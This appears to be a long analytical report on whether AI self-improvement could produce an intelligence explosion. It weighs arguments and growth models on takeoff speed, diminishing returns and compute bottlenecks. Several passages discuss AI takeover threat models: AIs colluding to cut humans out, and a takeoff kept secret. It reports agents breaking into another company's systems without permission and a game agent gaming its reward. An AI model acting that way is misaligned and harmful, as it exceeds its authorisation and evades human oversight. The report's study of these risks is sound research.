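Even if frequent releases let institutions watch every step, growth could be too fast for them to respond in time. Suppose a legislature starts writing a law at month 12 and takes a year to pass it. By the time the law takes effect, the newest model is 64 times as capable as the one the law was meant for.

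### Why a gradual takeoff can still be an existential threat

Many gradualists think AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Christiano is the clearest example. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) calls him a longstanding believer in a relatively gradual takeoff and reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon.

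Hanson is much less worried. A reader's comment on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of the two men's predictions, puts Hanson's estimate of AI doom below 1%. The commenter adds that many people, including Yudkowsky, would regard even Hanson's idea of a good future as a kind of doom. Their estimates may therefore differ partly because they define catastrophe differently.

In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky argued that a gradual, widely shared takeoff would not by itself protect people. Even if no AI got far ahead of the others, all of them together could leave humans behind. They might then easily agree to cut humans out, since humans would be slow, defenceless and contribute nothing. Hanson replied that AIs would need property rights and other institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and could not easily exterminate people without endangering those institutions. His answer depends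 on humans keeping a secure place in institutions that AIs would increasingly run.

Yudkowsky also said that his argument did not require a takeoff within a week and would still hold for one lasting two years. Hanson answered that if people noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought a project could stay secret for two years, though it might be difficult. The danger of a two-year takeoff would depend heavily on whether anyone outside the project could see what was happening.

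## The case that the threat is not credible

Gradualists such as Christiano still take the danger seriously, but other people dismiss it for several largely unrelated reasons. Some think AI will not set off an intelligence explosion, some think today's methods will never produce superintelligence, and others think people would survive and stay in charge even if superintelligence arrived.

A person can hold any one of these views and reject the other two. Without an explosion, AI could still become superintelligent over ten or twenty years. If today's methods reach a limit, researchers could find others. Only the view that people would stay in charge rules out the existential threat by itself, and it is the hardest of the three to test because no superintelligence exists.

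### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, argued against an intelligence explosion in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He is the only critic of the idea that Field and colleagues name in their review of earlier work.

Chollet argues that a mind works only together with a body, an upbringing and a culture, and that believers in an intelligence explosion mistakenly picture it as a brain in a jar that engineers can improve without limit. He doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, and notes that children who grow up without human company don't develop normal human abilities. He concludes that an AI with a superhuman brain would probably achieve no more in today's world than a smart person does. If intelligence alone gave people power, he argues, those with the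 highest IQs would already be solving the great open problems and taking over the world.

In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) similarly distinguish an individual's intelligence from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example by using tools.

Chollet also points out that self-improving systems are common and don't explode. Better robots build better robots, and rich investors have more money to invest. He thinks science may be the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI, and it advances steadily even though the effort going into it keeps growing. He judges that physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as it had in the previous fifty years. As knowledge grows, scientists need longer training and work in narrower fields.

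Yudkowsky answered Chollet point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded. He argued that all human brains have nearly the same size and design, so the cleverest people are weak evidence about what a different kind of mind could do. For example, humans have walked on the Moon, while the smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets.

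His other main example was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and far surpassed human players in three days. This shows that an AI can sometimes outdo human culture without learning from it. But Go has fixed rules, and a computer can play a whole game and score it in moments. An AI trying to improve AI would have to run real experiments, some of which take months.

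Neither Chollet nor Yudkowsky settles how fast self-improving systems progress. Chollet says they tend to improve linearly or level off. Yudkowsky points to the world economy, which has grown exponentially. That is a good answer to the claim of linear improvement, but growth at a constant 3% a year isn't an explosion, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent science has advanced steadily, but he blames human bureaucracy and would not expect a single AI to have that problem.

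Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, published a blog post with a simple model of how an intelligence explosion could fail to happen. In the model, a machine's rate of improvement depends on the logarithm of its intelligence. If its intelligence rises from 100 to 1,000,000 on some scale, the logarithm rises only from 2 to 6, so a machine 10,000 times as intelligent improves only three times as fast. Its intelligence therefore grows only slightly faster than linearly over time. According to the post, it is "very plausible" that designing machines has diminishing returns like those in chess, but nobody knows. That possibility alone refutes Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

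The more recent post *Lossy self-improvement* applies similar reasoning to today's AI companies. The writer argues that models become central to developing new models, but that each addition of agents and computing power brings more waste and repetition. He or she expects progress to look more linear than exponential, but still expects AI to destabilise society within a few years.

In 2017 Chollet could describe AI as "hyper specialized" in tasks such as playing Go or sorting images. Today a single model can write software and work on open problems in mathematics. This weakens his essay's claim that there is no such thing as general intelligence, at least for practical purposes, but it doesn't affect his point about the pace of science.

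### Whether the loop is strong enough

Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects further progress to be very fast, but he doubts that this will lead to an intelligence explosion, in which each model speeds up work on the next. Suppose AI raises a laboratory's pace from 10 units of progress a year to 20. If the pace then stays at 20, AI has given research a single boost. In an explosion, the pace would keep rising, to 40 and then 80.

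Naam wrote in September 2026 that he saw no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's study of Anthropic that autumn weakens this part of his case, although a single doubling of the pace could be a one-time boost.

Naam estimates that the loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" just to sustain itself. To get a factor like this, he needs an estimate of the loop's present strength and a threshold to compare it with. The model he uses comes from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. It describes each link in the loop by an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Progress accelerates without any growth in human labour or computing power if

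(effect of past progress on new progress) + (effect of better software on AI's ability) × (effect of AI's ability on research) > 1.

The first term is usually below 1 because discoveries get harder, so the AI loop has to make up the difference. In an invented example, if the first term is 0.4, the loop must supply the remaining 0.6. If a 1% improvement in software makes AI 0.4% more able, and a 1% gain in ability makes research 0.25% faster, the loop supplies only 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1, a sixth of what is needed. The result is so low because multiplying two modest effects together produces a very small one.

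Naam thinks the real effects are small because returns diminish at every step. For instance, he reports that token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold.

Cunningham and colleagues find a much smaller gap with their own numbers. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score for comparing AI models. They calculate that the acceleration would sustain itself only if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, that would make research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with about four times at 15% per point.

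On those figures, the loop needs to be about 1.7 times stronger, not five to ten. Cunningham and colleagues call their estimate rough, and Naam calls his factor tentative. Engineers' reports may also exaggerate how much research as a whole has sped up. But Cunningham and colleagues find that AI's contribution has been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Two of them had already written in a note for METR (2026) that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration." Both estimates put the loop below the threshold today, but they differ too much on how far below to show that it will stay there.

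Naam's factor also covers only the software loop. According to *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, automated research can offset diminishing returns by speeding up related fields and by raising economic output, which pays for more research.

Progress could also speed up suddenly and greatly without running away. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion*, a blog post, describes a model with a feedback strength of 0.7, below the level of 1 that a runaway must exceed. In that model, full automation still produces 3.5 years' worth of progress in its first year, with no additional computing power. This result depends on the model's assumptions.

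### What a million agents could add

Chan and colleagues estimated that one company could run the equivalent of millions of researchers. In a second post, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam asks how much those researchers would discover. He says Chan and colleagues assume that doubling the research workforce makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. In the experiments he reviews, extra agents help get through many problems quickly but add much less when the problem is hard.

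These assumptions lead to very different predictions for large numbers of agents. If results grew as the number of agents to the power of 0.1, doubling the results would take 1,024 times as many agents. Twenty million agents would achieve only about five times as much as one. Naam thinks the best evidence from large teams points to even weaker returns.

Yudkowsky used a chess match to argue against Chollet that one excellent mind can outdo a crowd, so a single AI might outdo human civilisation. In the match, Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated their moves online. But the result also suggests that a crowd of average AI agents may achieve little. Yudkowsky attributed the crowd's weakness to how slowly people communicate, and AI agents may not have that problem.

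In September 2026 OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in an 88-hour run. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* describes large teams of agents as a possible new way to turn computing power into better results, at least up to a point. OpenAI now sometimes trains models to work together, so older experiments with agents not trained this way may underestimate what teams can do. Naam answers that the number of agents OpenAI ran doesn't show how much each one contributed. OpenAI could measure this by running the same models on equally hard problems in teams of 10, 100 and 10,000.

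Noah Smith thinks the dispute may matter less than it seems. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, he says AI will become superhuman in most fields within fairly few years even at its present steady pace. In that case, people would have to deal with superintelligence even if Naam is right about the explosion.

### Whether language models can get there

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, doubts that language models can lead to human-level intelligence. In 2023, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he and Jacob Browning wrote that a system that learned only from language would "never approximate human intelligence". Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) quotes the passage and explains their alternative, in which machines learn by interacting directly with the world. LeCun said in 2024 that general intelligence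 was "not going to be an event" and would take years, maybe decades.

Many researchers shared his doubts about existing methods. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. Brookings also describes a test by Apple researchers in which models that reason step by step failed completely on harder versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi.

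Later results have weakened the argument based on models' poor reasoning. Patel points out that in 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and within about three years they had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. But a computer can check many mathematical answers, so success in mathematics is weaker evidence that models could manage a company or run a biology laboratory.

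LeCun's remark about learning from language alone also applies less to today's systems than to those of 2023, because models now learn from their own attempts at programming and mathematics as well. This is still far from learning how the physical world works, so his objection partly holds.

Tom Reed makes a newer version of this argument in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026). He accepts that AI may automate AI research but denies that superintelligence in every field would quickly follow. He argues that an AI needs practice to get good at most things, and that for most kinds of work the data it would need for practice don't exist. Companies would have to collect the data by putting AI to work in the real world, which is slow and expensive. Cunningham and colleagues allow for something similar when they separate a narrow ability to improve AI from the broader abilities that matter to the economy.

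Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* gives the optimists' answer, which is that an AI that excels at AI research might discover how to learn as efficiently as people do. It could then learn new fields mostly from data it generated itself, with only a little from the real world. Nobody has yet shown that this is possible, and according to Transformer it will probably require new methods. That is a reason to doubt that today's methods are enough, but automated researchers might find the new ones.

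Brookings mentions a more philosophical objection from Shannon Vallor, who argues that general intelligence requires the capacity to feel and that language models have no mechanism for it. Even if she is right about the meaning of "intelligence", the threat depends on what AI can do, and an AI that feels nothing could still break into a computer or design a weapon.

### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case that AI can become very capable without threatening human existence. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they consider normal technologies even though both transformed society, and they object to treating AI like "a separate species". They call AI "normal" to describe it today, to predict its foreseeable future and to recommend how people should treat it.

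Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what an AI can do from the power it has over the world. In a presentation, Narayanan separates inventing a method, such as the language model, from building a product with it, such as a code editor. People then have to start using the product and adapt their work to it. A model may pass a medical exam, but doctors won't use it to treat patients until a company has built a product for them, regulators have approved it and hospitals have changed their routines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption in safety-critical fields to lag decades behind what the technology can do. Physical work also takes time, however capable the software is. These delays give people many chances to notice problems and limit what AI controls.

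*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to their essay, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. Unlike electricity, AI can already do part of the research on its own successor.

Adoption may also be much faster inside AI companies than in hospitals, since a company doesn't need customers to start using its own AI system for research. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected them to release those models publicly. A few companies could change very quickly while the rest of the economy looked quite normal.

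The Hugging Face attack challenges the slow-adoption argument more directly, because OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems without anyone there having adopted them. Slow adoption limits the power that people choose to give AI, but it doesn't stop an AI from taking access without permission. Still, breaking into one company gives an AI far less power than controlling a country's factories, power stations and armed forces would.

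Another argument against the threat is that AI systems are only tools. A Brookings article says that even a superintelligent AI would do nothing unless people told it to, but it also explains why this isn't enough to rule out danger. Researchers once trained an AI on a racing game by rewarding it for points, and it learned to go round in circles collecting them instead of finishing the race as the researchers wanted. The article concludes that building a superintelligence before solving this problem would be extremely risky.

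In July 2025, Brookings thought there was still "plenty of time" because it saw no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. Later developments have weakened this reassurance more than the others. By 2026, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems and that this was speeding up its work, although it said full self-improvement was "not inevitable".

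## Whether AI research can outrun diminishing returns

Chan and colleagues think AI could set off an intelligence explosion, and Naam doubts it, but both accept that discoveries get harder once researchers have made the easy ones. They disagree about whether a workforce of AIs doing research would grow fast enough to make up for this.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the problem with a toy example. One AI researcher, running on a fixed set of computers, writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two researchers need three months to write the six, and four researchers need four and a half months to write the 18. The workforce keeps doubling,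 but each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress keeps slowing.

If the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes four and a half, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month. If this pattern continued forever, efficiency would pass every finite level within eight months.

Research gets harder in both versions. Progress slows in the first because the number of papers needed triples while the workforce doubles. Progress speeds up in the second because the number of papers needed rises by only half.

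### The research equation

The economist Charles Jones published a general equation for this in 1995. He was writing about technology in the whole economy, but most recent models of self-improving AI use some form of it:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, so if A doubles, the same computers can do twice as much AI work. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how fast A is rising. L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

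The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.7, they make progress only about 1.6 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. Ord calls this the "stepping-on-toes effect".

The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

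growth rate of A = δ × L^λ / A^β

If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate halves every time A doubles. For any β above 0, a fixed workforce makes slower and slower progress in percentage terms.

Full automation changes the equation because better software also means more researchers. If C is a fixed amount of computing power, the amount of AI labour it can support is

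L = C × A.

Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

and therefore

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β).

Since δ and C are constant, the growth rate rises with A only if λ is greater than β. Researchers usually express this as the ratio r = λ/β, and progress accelerates if r is above 1. In the toy example, r is about 0.63 in the version that fizzles and about 1.7 in the version that explodes.

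Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent 1+λ−β, which this report calls p. This report's r is above 1 exactly when p is, but their values can differ. If λ is 1 and β is 2/3, for example, r is 1.5 and p is about 1.33. A grows linearly if p is 0, exponentially if p is 1, and faster than exponentially if p is above 1.

### Two worked cases

Suppose AI takes over all software research at a time when A is growing at a rate of ln 3, or about 1.1, a year. At that rate, if it stayed constant, A would triple every year. Solving the equation gives the pace after t years, compared with the pace at the start:

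relative pace = 1 / (1 − (λ−β) × ln 3 × t)

In the first case, λ is 1 and β is 2/3, so λ−β is 1/3. The denominator falls to 0.1 after 2.46 years, and progress is then ten times as fast as at the start. In the second case, λ is 2/3 and β is 1, so λ−β is −1/3. After the same 2.46 years, the denominator has risen to 1.9, and progress has slowed to about 53% of its starting pace.

| λ−β | Pace after 2.46 years | Software efficiency after 2.46 years |
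|---|---:|---:|
| 1/3 | 10 times the starting pace | 1,000 times the starting level |
| 0 | unchanged | about 15 times |
| −1/3 | about 53% | about 7 times |

Most of the acceleration comes late. In the first case, after one year progress is about 1.6 times as fast as at the start, and after two years it is 3.7 times as fast. It reaches ten times the starting speed less than six months later.

In this model, A would become infinite after about 2.7 years, so the model must break down before then. Ord shows that faster-than-exponential growth does not have to reach infinity in a finite time. If each researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the total number of researchers, growth would eventually overtake any exponential, but A would always stay finite.

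Progress could also be very fast for a while even with r below 1. When AI first takes over research, the workforce might suddenly become much larger, which would speed up progress immediately, whatever the value of r. Forethought guesses that software efficiency might go from doubling every six months to every month or two. In its example with r at 0.7, the first doubling takes a month and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Each doubling takes longer than the last, but software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in about ten months.

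### Ideas getting harder to find

The best-known evidence on diminishing returns comes from outside AI, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists. According to Chan and colleagues, it found that fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed substantially more research labour to keep progressing at the same rate.

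This is strong evidence that β is above 0 in those fields, and it counts against any theory in which a fixed number of researchers makes ever faster progress. But an intelligence explosion requires β to be below λ, not below 0, because better software would increase the number of researchers.

In a hypothetical field, the technology's performance doubles every two years while the research workforce doubles every ten. Ideas are getting harder to find, since keeping the same pace takes twice as many people each decade. But performance doubles five times for every doubling of the workforce, so r is 5. If the technology could do its own research, progress would accelerate sharply.

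Chan and colleagues also point out that Bloom's paper measures research effort in money, which pays for equipment as well as people. They are interested in what happens when only labour grows, and r is lower when effort is defined that way. So even a high r from another industry would not apply directly to AI software.

### Estimates for AI

Researchers can estimate r before AI has automated anything. If software efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, then

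r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research effort.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from rewards) and language models. It measures research effort by the number of papers published in each subfield, and takes the rate of software progress from earlier studies. Its central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models.

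All three estimates are above the threshold, but the uncertainty is large. Given the model and data, the true value for language models has a 90% chance of being between about 1.1 and 3.2. The 90% ranges for the other two subfields are 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7, so the data for those subfields are also consistent with a fizzle.

Counting papers is a crude way to measure research. The transformer, for example, uses a technique inspired by work in computer vision, which a count of language papers would miss. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of software progress for each subfield, so they had to assume that the rate was constant.

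They tried a second method using figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Each year, the company's computing power grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language-model software roughly tripled. They gave computing power two-thirds of the weight, to match its estimated share of research spending, and calculated an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold.

This method has the opposite problem, because it leaves out everyone who does not work at OpenAI. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including it would lower the estimated growth of research effort and raise r. Ho and Whitfill add that ideas from outside the big companies may matter less, since it is often unclear whether those ideas work on the largest models.

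Cunningham and colleagues also end up close to the threshold. They assume that research effort and software efficiency both triple each year, which makes r exactly 1. But they list other published estimates of software progress, and r depends heavily on which is right. The table keeps their assumption that research effort triples each year. "Pretraining" is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from a huge amount of text.

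| Estimate of software progress | Gain per year | Resulting r |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, the estimate Cunningham and colleagues use | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All stages of development, lower estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All stages of development, higher estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

These estimates do not all measure the same thing, so the table is only a rough check. Still, r can fall well below or well above the threshold depending only on which estimate of the past rate of software improvement is used.

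Forethought was more confident in its 2025 analysis, which found that AI software is probably improving faster than the research effort behind it. It relied most on a median estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. It also cited central estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. All of these estimates came from Epoch AI, the research group that also published Ho and Whitfill's work, and they rest on similar methods. Their agreement is therefore weaker support than if separate teams had reached them in different ways.

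### From r to a tenfold pace

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's figures to calculate how quickly AI progress might accelerate. They average the central estimates for the three subfields and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so λ−β is 0.39. Each doubling of software efficiency then makes progress about 1.31 times as fast, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long.

They start from an estimate that software efficiency now doubles every 4.5 months. A tenfold pace requires about 8.5 further doublings. Rounding up to nine, they get

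4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months,

or about a year and a half. After that, AI would make as much progress in five weeks as it now makes in a year. This assumes that AI has fully automated the research, that r stays the same and that nothing else holds progress back.

The worked case above took about a year longer to reach the same pace, mainly because it started more slowly. Its starting growth rate of ln 3 a year corresponds to a doubling every 7.6 months. If it had started with a doubling every 4.5 months, it would have taken about 1.5 years rather than 2.5. Raising λ−β from 0.33 to 0.39 without changing the starting pace would have saved only about four months.

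The value of λ is a problem for this calculation. If λ is 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. Twice as many researchers working independently would only double the pace, even if nobody duplicated anyone else's work, so a λ of 1.40 requires a larger workforce to make each researcher more productive too. Ho and Whitfill say values above 1 are unrealistic. They don't have enough data to estimate λ and β well separately, but hope their estimates of the ratio r are reasonably good.

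That may be enough to say whether progress would accelerate, which depends on the ratio λ/β, but not how fast, which depends on the difference λ−β. If λ were 0.7 and β were 0.505, r would be the same, but the difference would be half as large and reaching a tenfold pace would take about twice as long. So Chan and colleagues could be right that r is above 1 but wrong about the year and a half.

Their calculation could also underestimate how fast AI would progress, because it starts at today's pace and leaves out any jump when millions of AI researchers first start work.

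Even on their figures, the acceleration would not look sudden at first. After a year, progress would be about three times as fast as at the start, and most of the rise to tenfold would come over the next five months. By then, software would be several hundred times as efficient. That may or may not amount to superintelligence, because A measures how much work AI can do on a given set of computers, not how clever it is.

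### Why past returns may not carry over

The step L = C × A is exact if A measures the efficiency of running a model, since halving the computing power each AI researcher needs lets a company run twice as many. But the existing estimates of r for AI use the efficiency of training, which is how little computing power it takes to build a model of a given ability. Companies often use gains in training efficiency to build a better model rather than to build the same model with less computing power. The estimates therefore assume that a better model is equivalent to proportionally more researchers, which Chan and colleagues call questionable.

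The efficiency model could be too cautious. Ho and Whitfill note that even an infinite number of copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, would arguably have little effect on the world. Similarly, a huge number of mediocre researchers might never equal one genius, so a smarter model could add far more than the equation allows. Ord regards the efficiency model as something of a lower bound for a similar reason: AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. But intelligence may have grown much more slowly than efficiency, and if so, measuring it directly would lower r.

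Past software progress also happened while companies were rapidly buying more computers. Some discoveries, such as the transformer, pay off mainly at large scale. If growing computing power produced some of the improvement that the estimates credit to research, the estimates are too high for a future in which AI labour grows but computing power does not. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme possibility in which better algorithms stop helping once they outgrow the computing power available for training. They also offer a more hopeful explanation, which is that researchers may have found methods that suit large computers because they expected to have them, and might find different methods if they were limited to the computers they already had.

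Another problem is how far the equation has to be extrapolated. Jones wrote it for an economy in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. In an intelligence explosion, the number could grow by several orders of magnitude in a few years. The equation sets no limit on how much work researchers can do at the same time, so an infinite workforce would make infinite progress immediately. In reality, some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Ho and Whitfill mention an alternative equation by the economist Phil Trammell, in which the current state of software limits how much extra researchers can achieve. That equation is harder to estimate from data.

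Dividing one growth rate by the other is also reliable only while growth is steady. Suppose research effort and software efficiency have both been tripling each year, so that r is 1. Then a company puts AI agents to work, and research effort starts growing tenfold a year. If software progress takes time to respond, dividing the growth rates will at first give about 0.5, even though neither λ nor β has changed. Research effort may already be speeding up in this way. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's report in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Estimates of r from this period could therefore be too low unless they allow for the delay.

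Even if r is above 1 when AI takes over research, it cannot stay there forever, because software will eventually reach physical limits. Progress could stall earlier if AI is good at improving only some parts of the process. Suppose training a model takes two steps, each using half of the computing power, and AI makes one step 100 times as efficient. The computing power needed falls only from 100 units to 50.5, so training becomes less than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". The acceleration would continue only if AI also learned to speed up the other step.

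The largest adjustment to r comes from computing power for experiments. When Ho and Whitfill allow for a fixed supply of it, each of their central estimates falls to about a third of its previous value, which puts them all below 1. The size of that correction depends on how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025) investigated this question in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data from four AI laboratories.

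## Whether experiments and training time would slow the loop

AI researchers test their ideas by running experiments, which take computing power and time. Automation could give a company millions of extra researchers, but they would have to share the computers it already had, because chip factories and data centres take years to build. The slowdown would depend on how well researchers can manage with fewer experiments each.

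### Ten times the researchers, the same machines

Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and enough computing power for 1,000 experiments a month. AI then gives it the equivalent of 1,000 researchers, but no new machines. Each researcher can now run one experiment a month instead of ten.

The extra researchers might make up for limited computing power by choosing their experiments more carefully, or by learning the same things from smaller ones. Economists would then call labour and computing power substitutes. But if nobody can tell whether an idea works without a large test, the two are complements, and the extra researchers will spend most of their time waiting for computing time.

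The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures where a laboratory falls between these extremes. Labour and computing power are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. A standard formula for research effort F, with computing power K and labour L given equal weight, is

F = (½ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The table shows how much F rises when L grows and K stays the same. The equal weights are only for illustration.

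| σ | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times the effort | 330 times | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | no limit |
| 0.89 | 2.9 times | 16 times | about 325 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| close to 0 | no change | no change | no change |

Whenever σ is below 1, adding researchers can speed up a laboratory only up to a limit. But if σ is just slightly below 1, the laboratory could speed up enormously before reaching that limit.

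### Two estimates from the same laboratories

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have responded by buying much more computing power per employee. They did, and the estimate of σ was 2.58, well above 1.

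Whitfill and Wu then tried a different model, in which progress depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest training run. Computing power has become cheaper, but the largest runs have grown so much that each of these experiments now costs more. With this model, they estimated σ at −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more experiments.

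The two models lead to opposite conclusions about an intelligence explosion. If σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is that r is above 1, as in the previous section. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because even a fixed number of human researchers would then make ever faster progress.

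Neither estimate is very secure. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing power each company used for research. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, which is a serious problem for a model about the effect of that number. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

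The data behind the 2.58 estimate are better, but Whitfill and Wu got 0.89 when they calculated computing prices another way. They describe the two results as qualitatively similar, although 0.89 is below 1 and 2.58 is above it. The difference might not matter much at first. In the table, ten times as many researchers produce 2.9 times the effort at 0.89 and 4.6 times at 2.58.

The more important question is whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Chan and colleagues find evidence on both sides. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale, but researchers can already predict some things about large models from very small ones, and AI might improve these predictions. If experiments at a thousandth of the full size gave accurate results, a company could run a thousand for the price of one full-size test.

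More efficient software alone does not solve the problem. It reduces the computing power a given experiment needs, but it also lets the company train a more powerful model on the same machines, and experiments at the new model's scale need as much computing power as before. Chan and colleagues suggest other ways around the limit, such as looking for improvements that don't require experiments. If none of these work and σ is close to zero, a shortage of computing power would keep a takeoff from happening within months.

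### Steps that have to happen in order

More computers would not remove every delay. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of engineers trying to raise the productivity of a factory that makes robots. However many engineers join the project, they won't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They have to find an improvement, install it and test it, and doubling productivity will probably take several rounds of this.

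AI experiments have the same problem, because many of their calculations depend on the results of earlier ones. With more chips, a company can run more experiments at once, but it needs faster chips or other new technology to finish each one sooner.

Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for whatever allows more researchers to work usefully at the same time, such as Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents. He argues that what happens after automation depends on how fast this technology improves. If it keeps up with the number of AI researchers, the explosion is no slower. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than AI software, the explosion is slower. If it improves more slowly than AI software, automation might speed up research without making it accelerate indefinitely.

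AI agents may be much easier to coordinate than people, since a new copy can start with everything the others know. Trammell therefore expects that automation could cause a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together, and he still thinks it will probably lead to a technological explosion. He mainly objects that the usual forecasts of when this will happen leave out a factor few people have studied.

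### How long each generation takes

Ord considers the delay in the loop as a whole. An AI system has to produce its successor before that successor can help produce the next one, and Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. The equations in the previous section omit this delay and treat self-improvement as continuous, as if every advance sped up research immediately.

As in Solomonoff's series, suppose each generation takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes three months, the total is

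3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 + … = 6 months.

Infinitely many generations would fit into six months, so the AI's ability would pass every finite level even if each generation added only the same fixed amount. If every generation instead takes three months, ability can still grow very quickly, but it cannot become infinite by any particular date because only finitely many generations will have passed.

Ord proves that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation times shrink quickly enough to have a finite total and the gains add up without limit. Even enormous gains in each generation can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly.

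Ord thinks it is highly unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI may need only seconds to improve its scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out tasks, but improving the training process takes months, and developing a new way to manufacture chips can take decades. The quickest loops change only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of improvements soon unless the rest improves too. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also finds that once research is fast enough, the length of the development cycle becomes a limit.

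But a hard takeoff doesn't require infinite growth. If the first generation took 3 months, the second 3/2 months, the third 3/3 months, and so on, the total time would have no finite limit, so by Ord's theorem there would be no singularity. But 30 generations would still fit into the first year, and more than 1,600 into the first two years.

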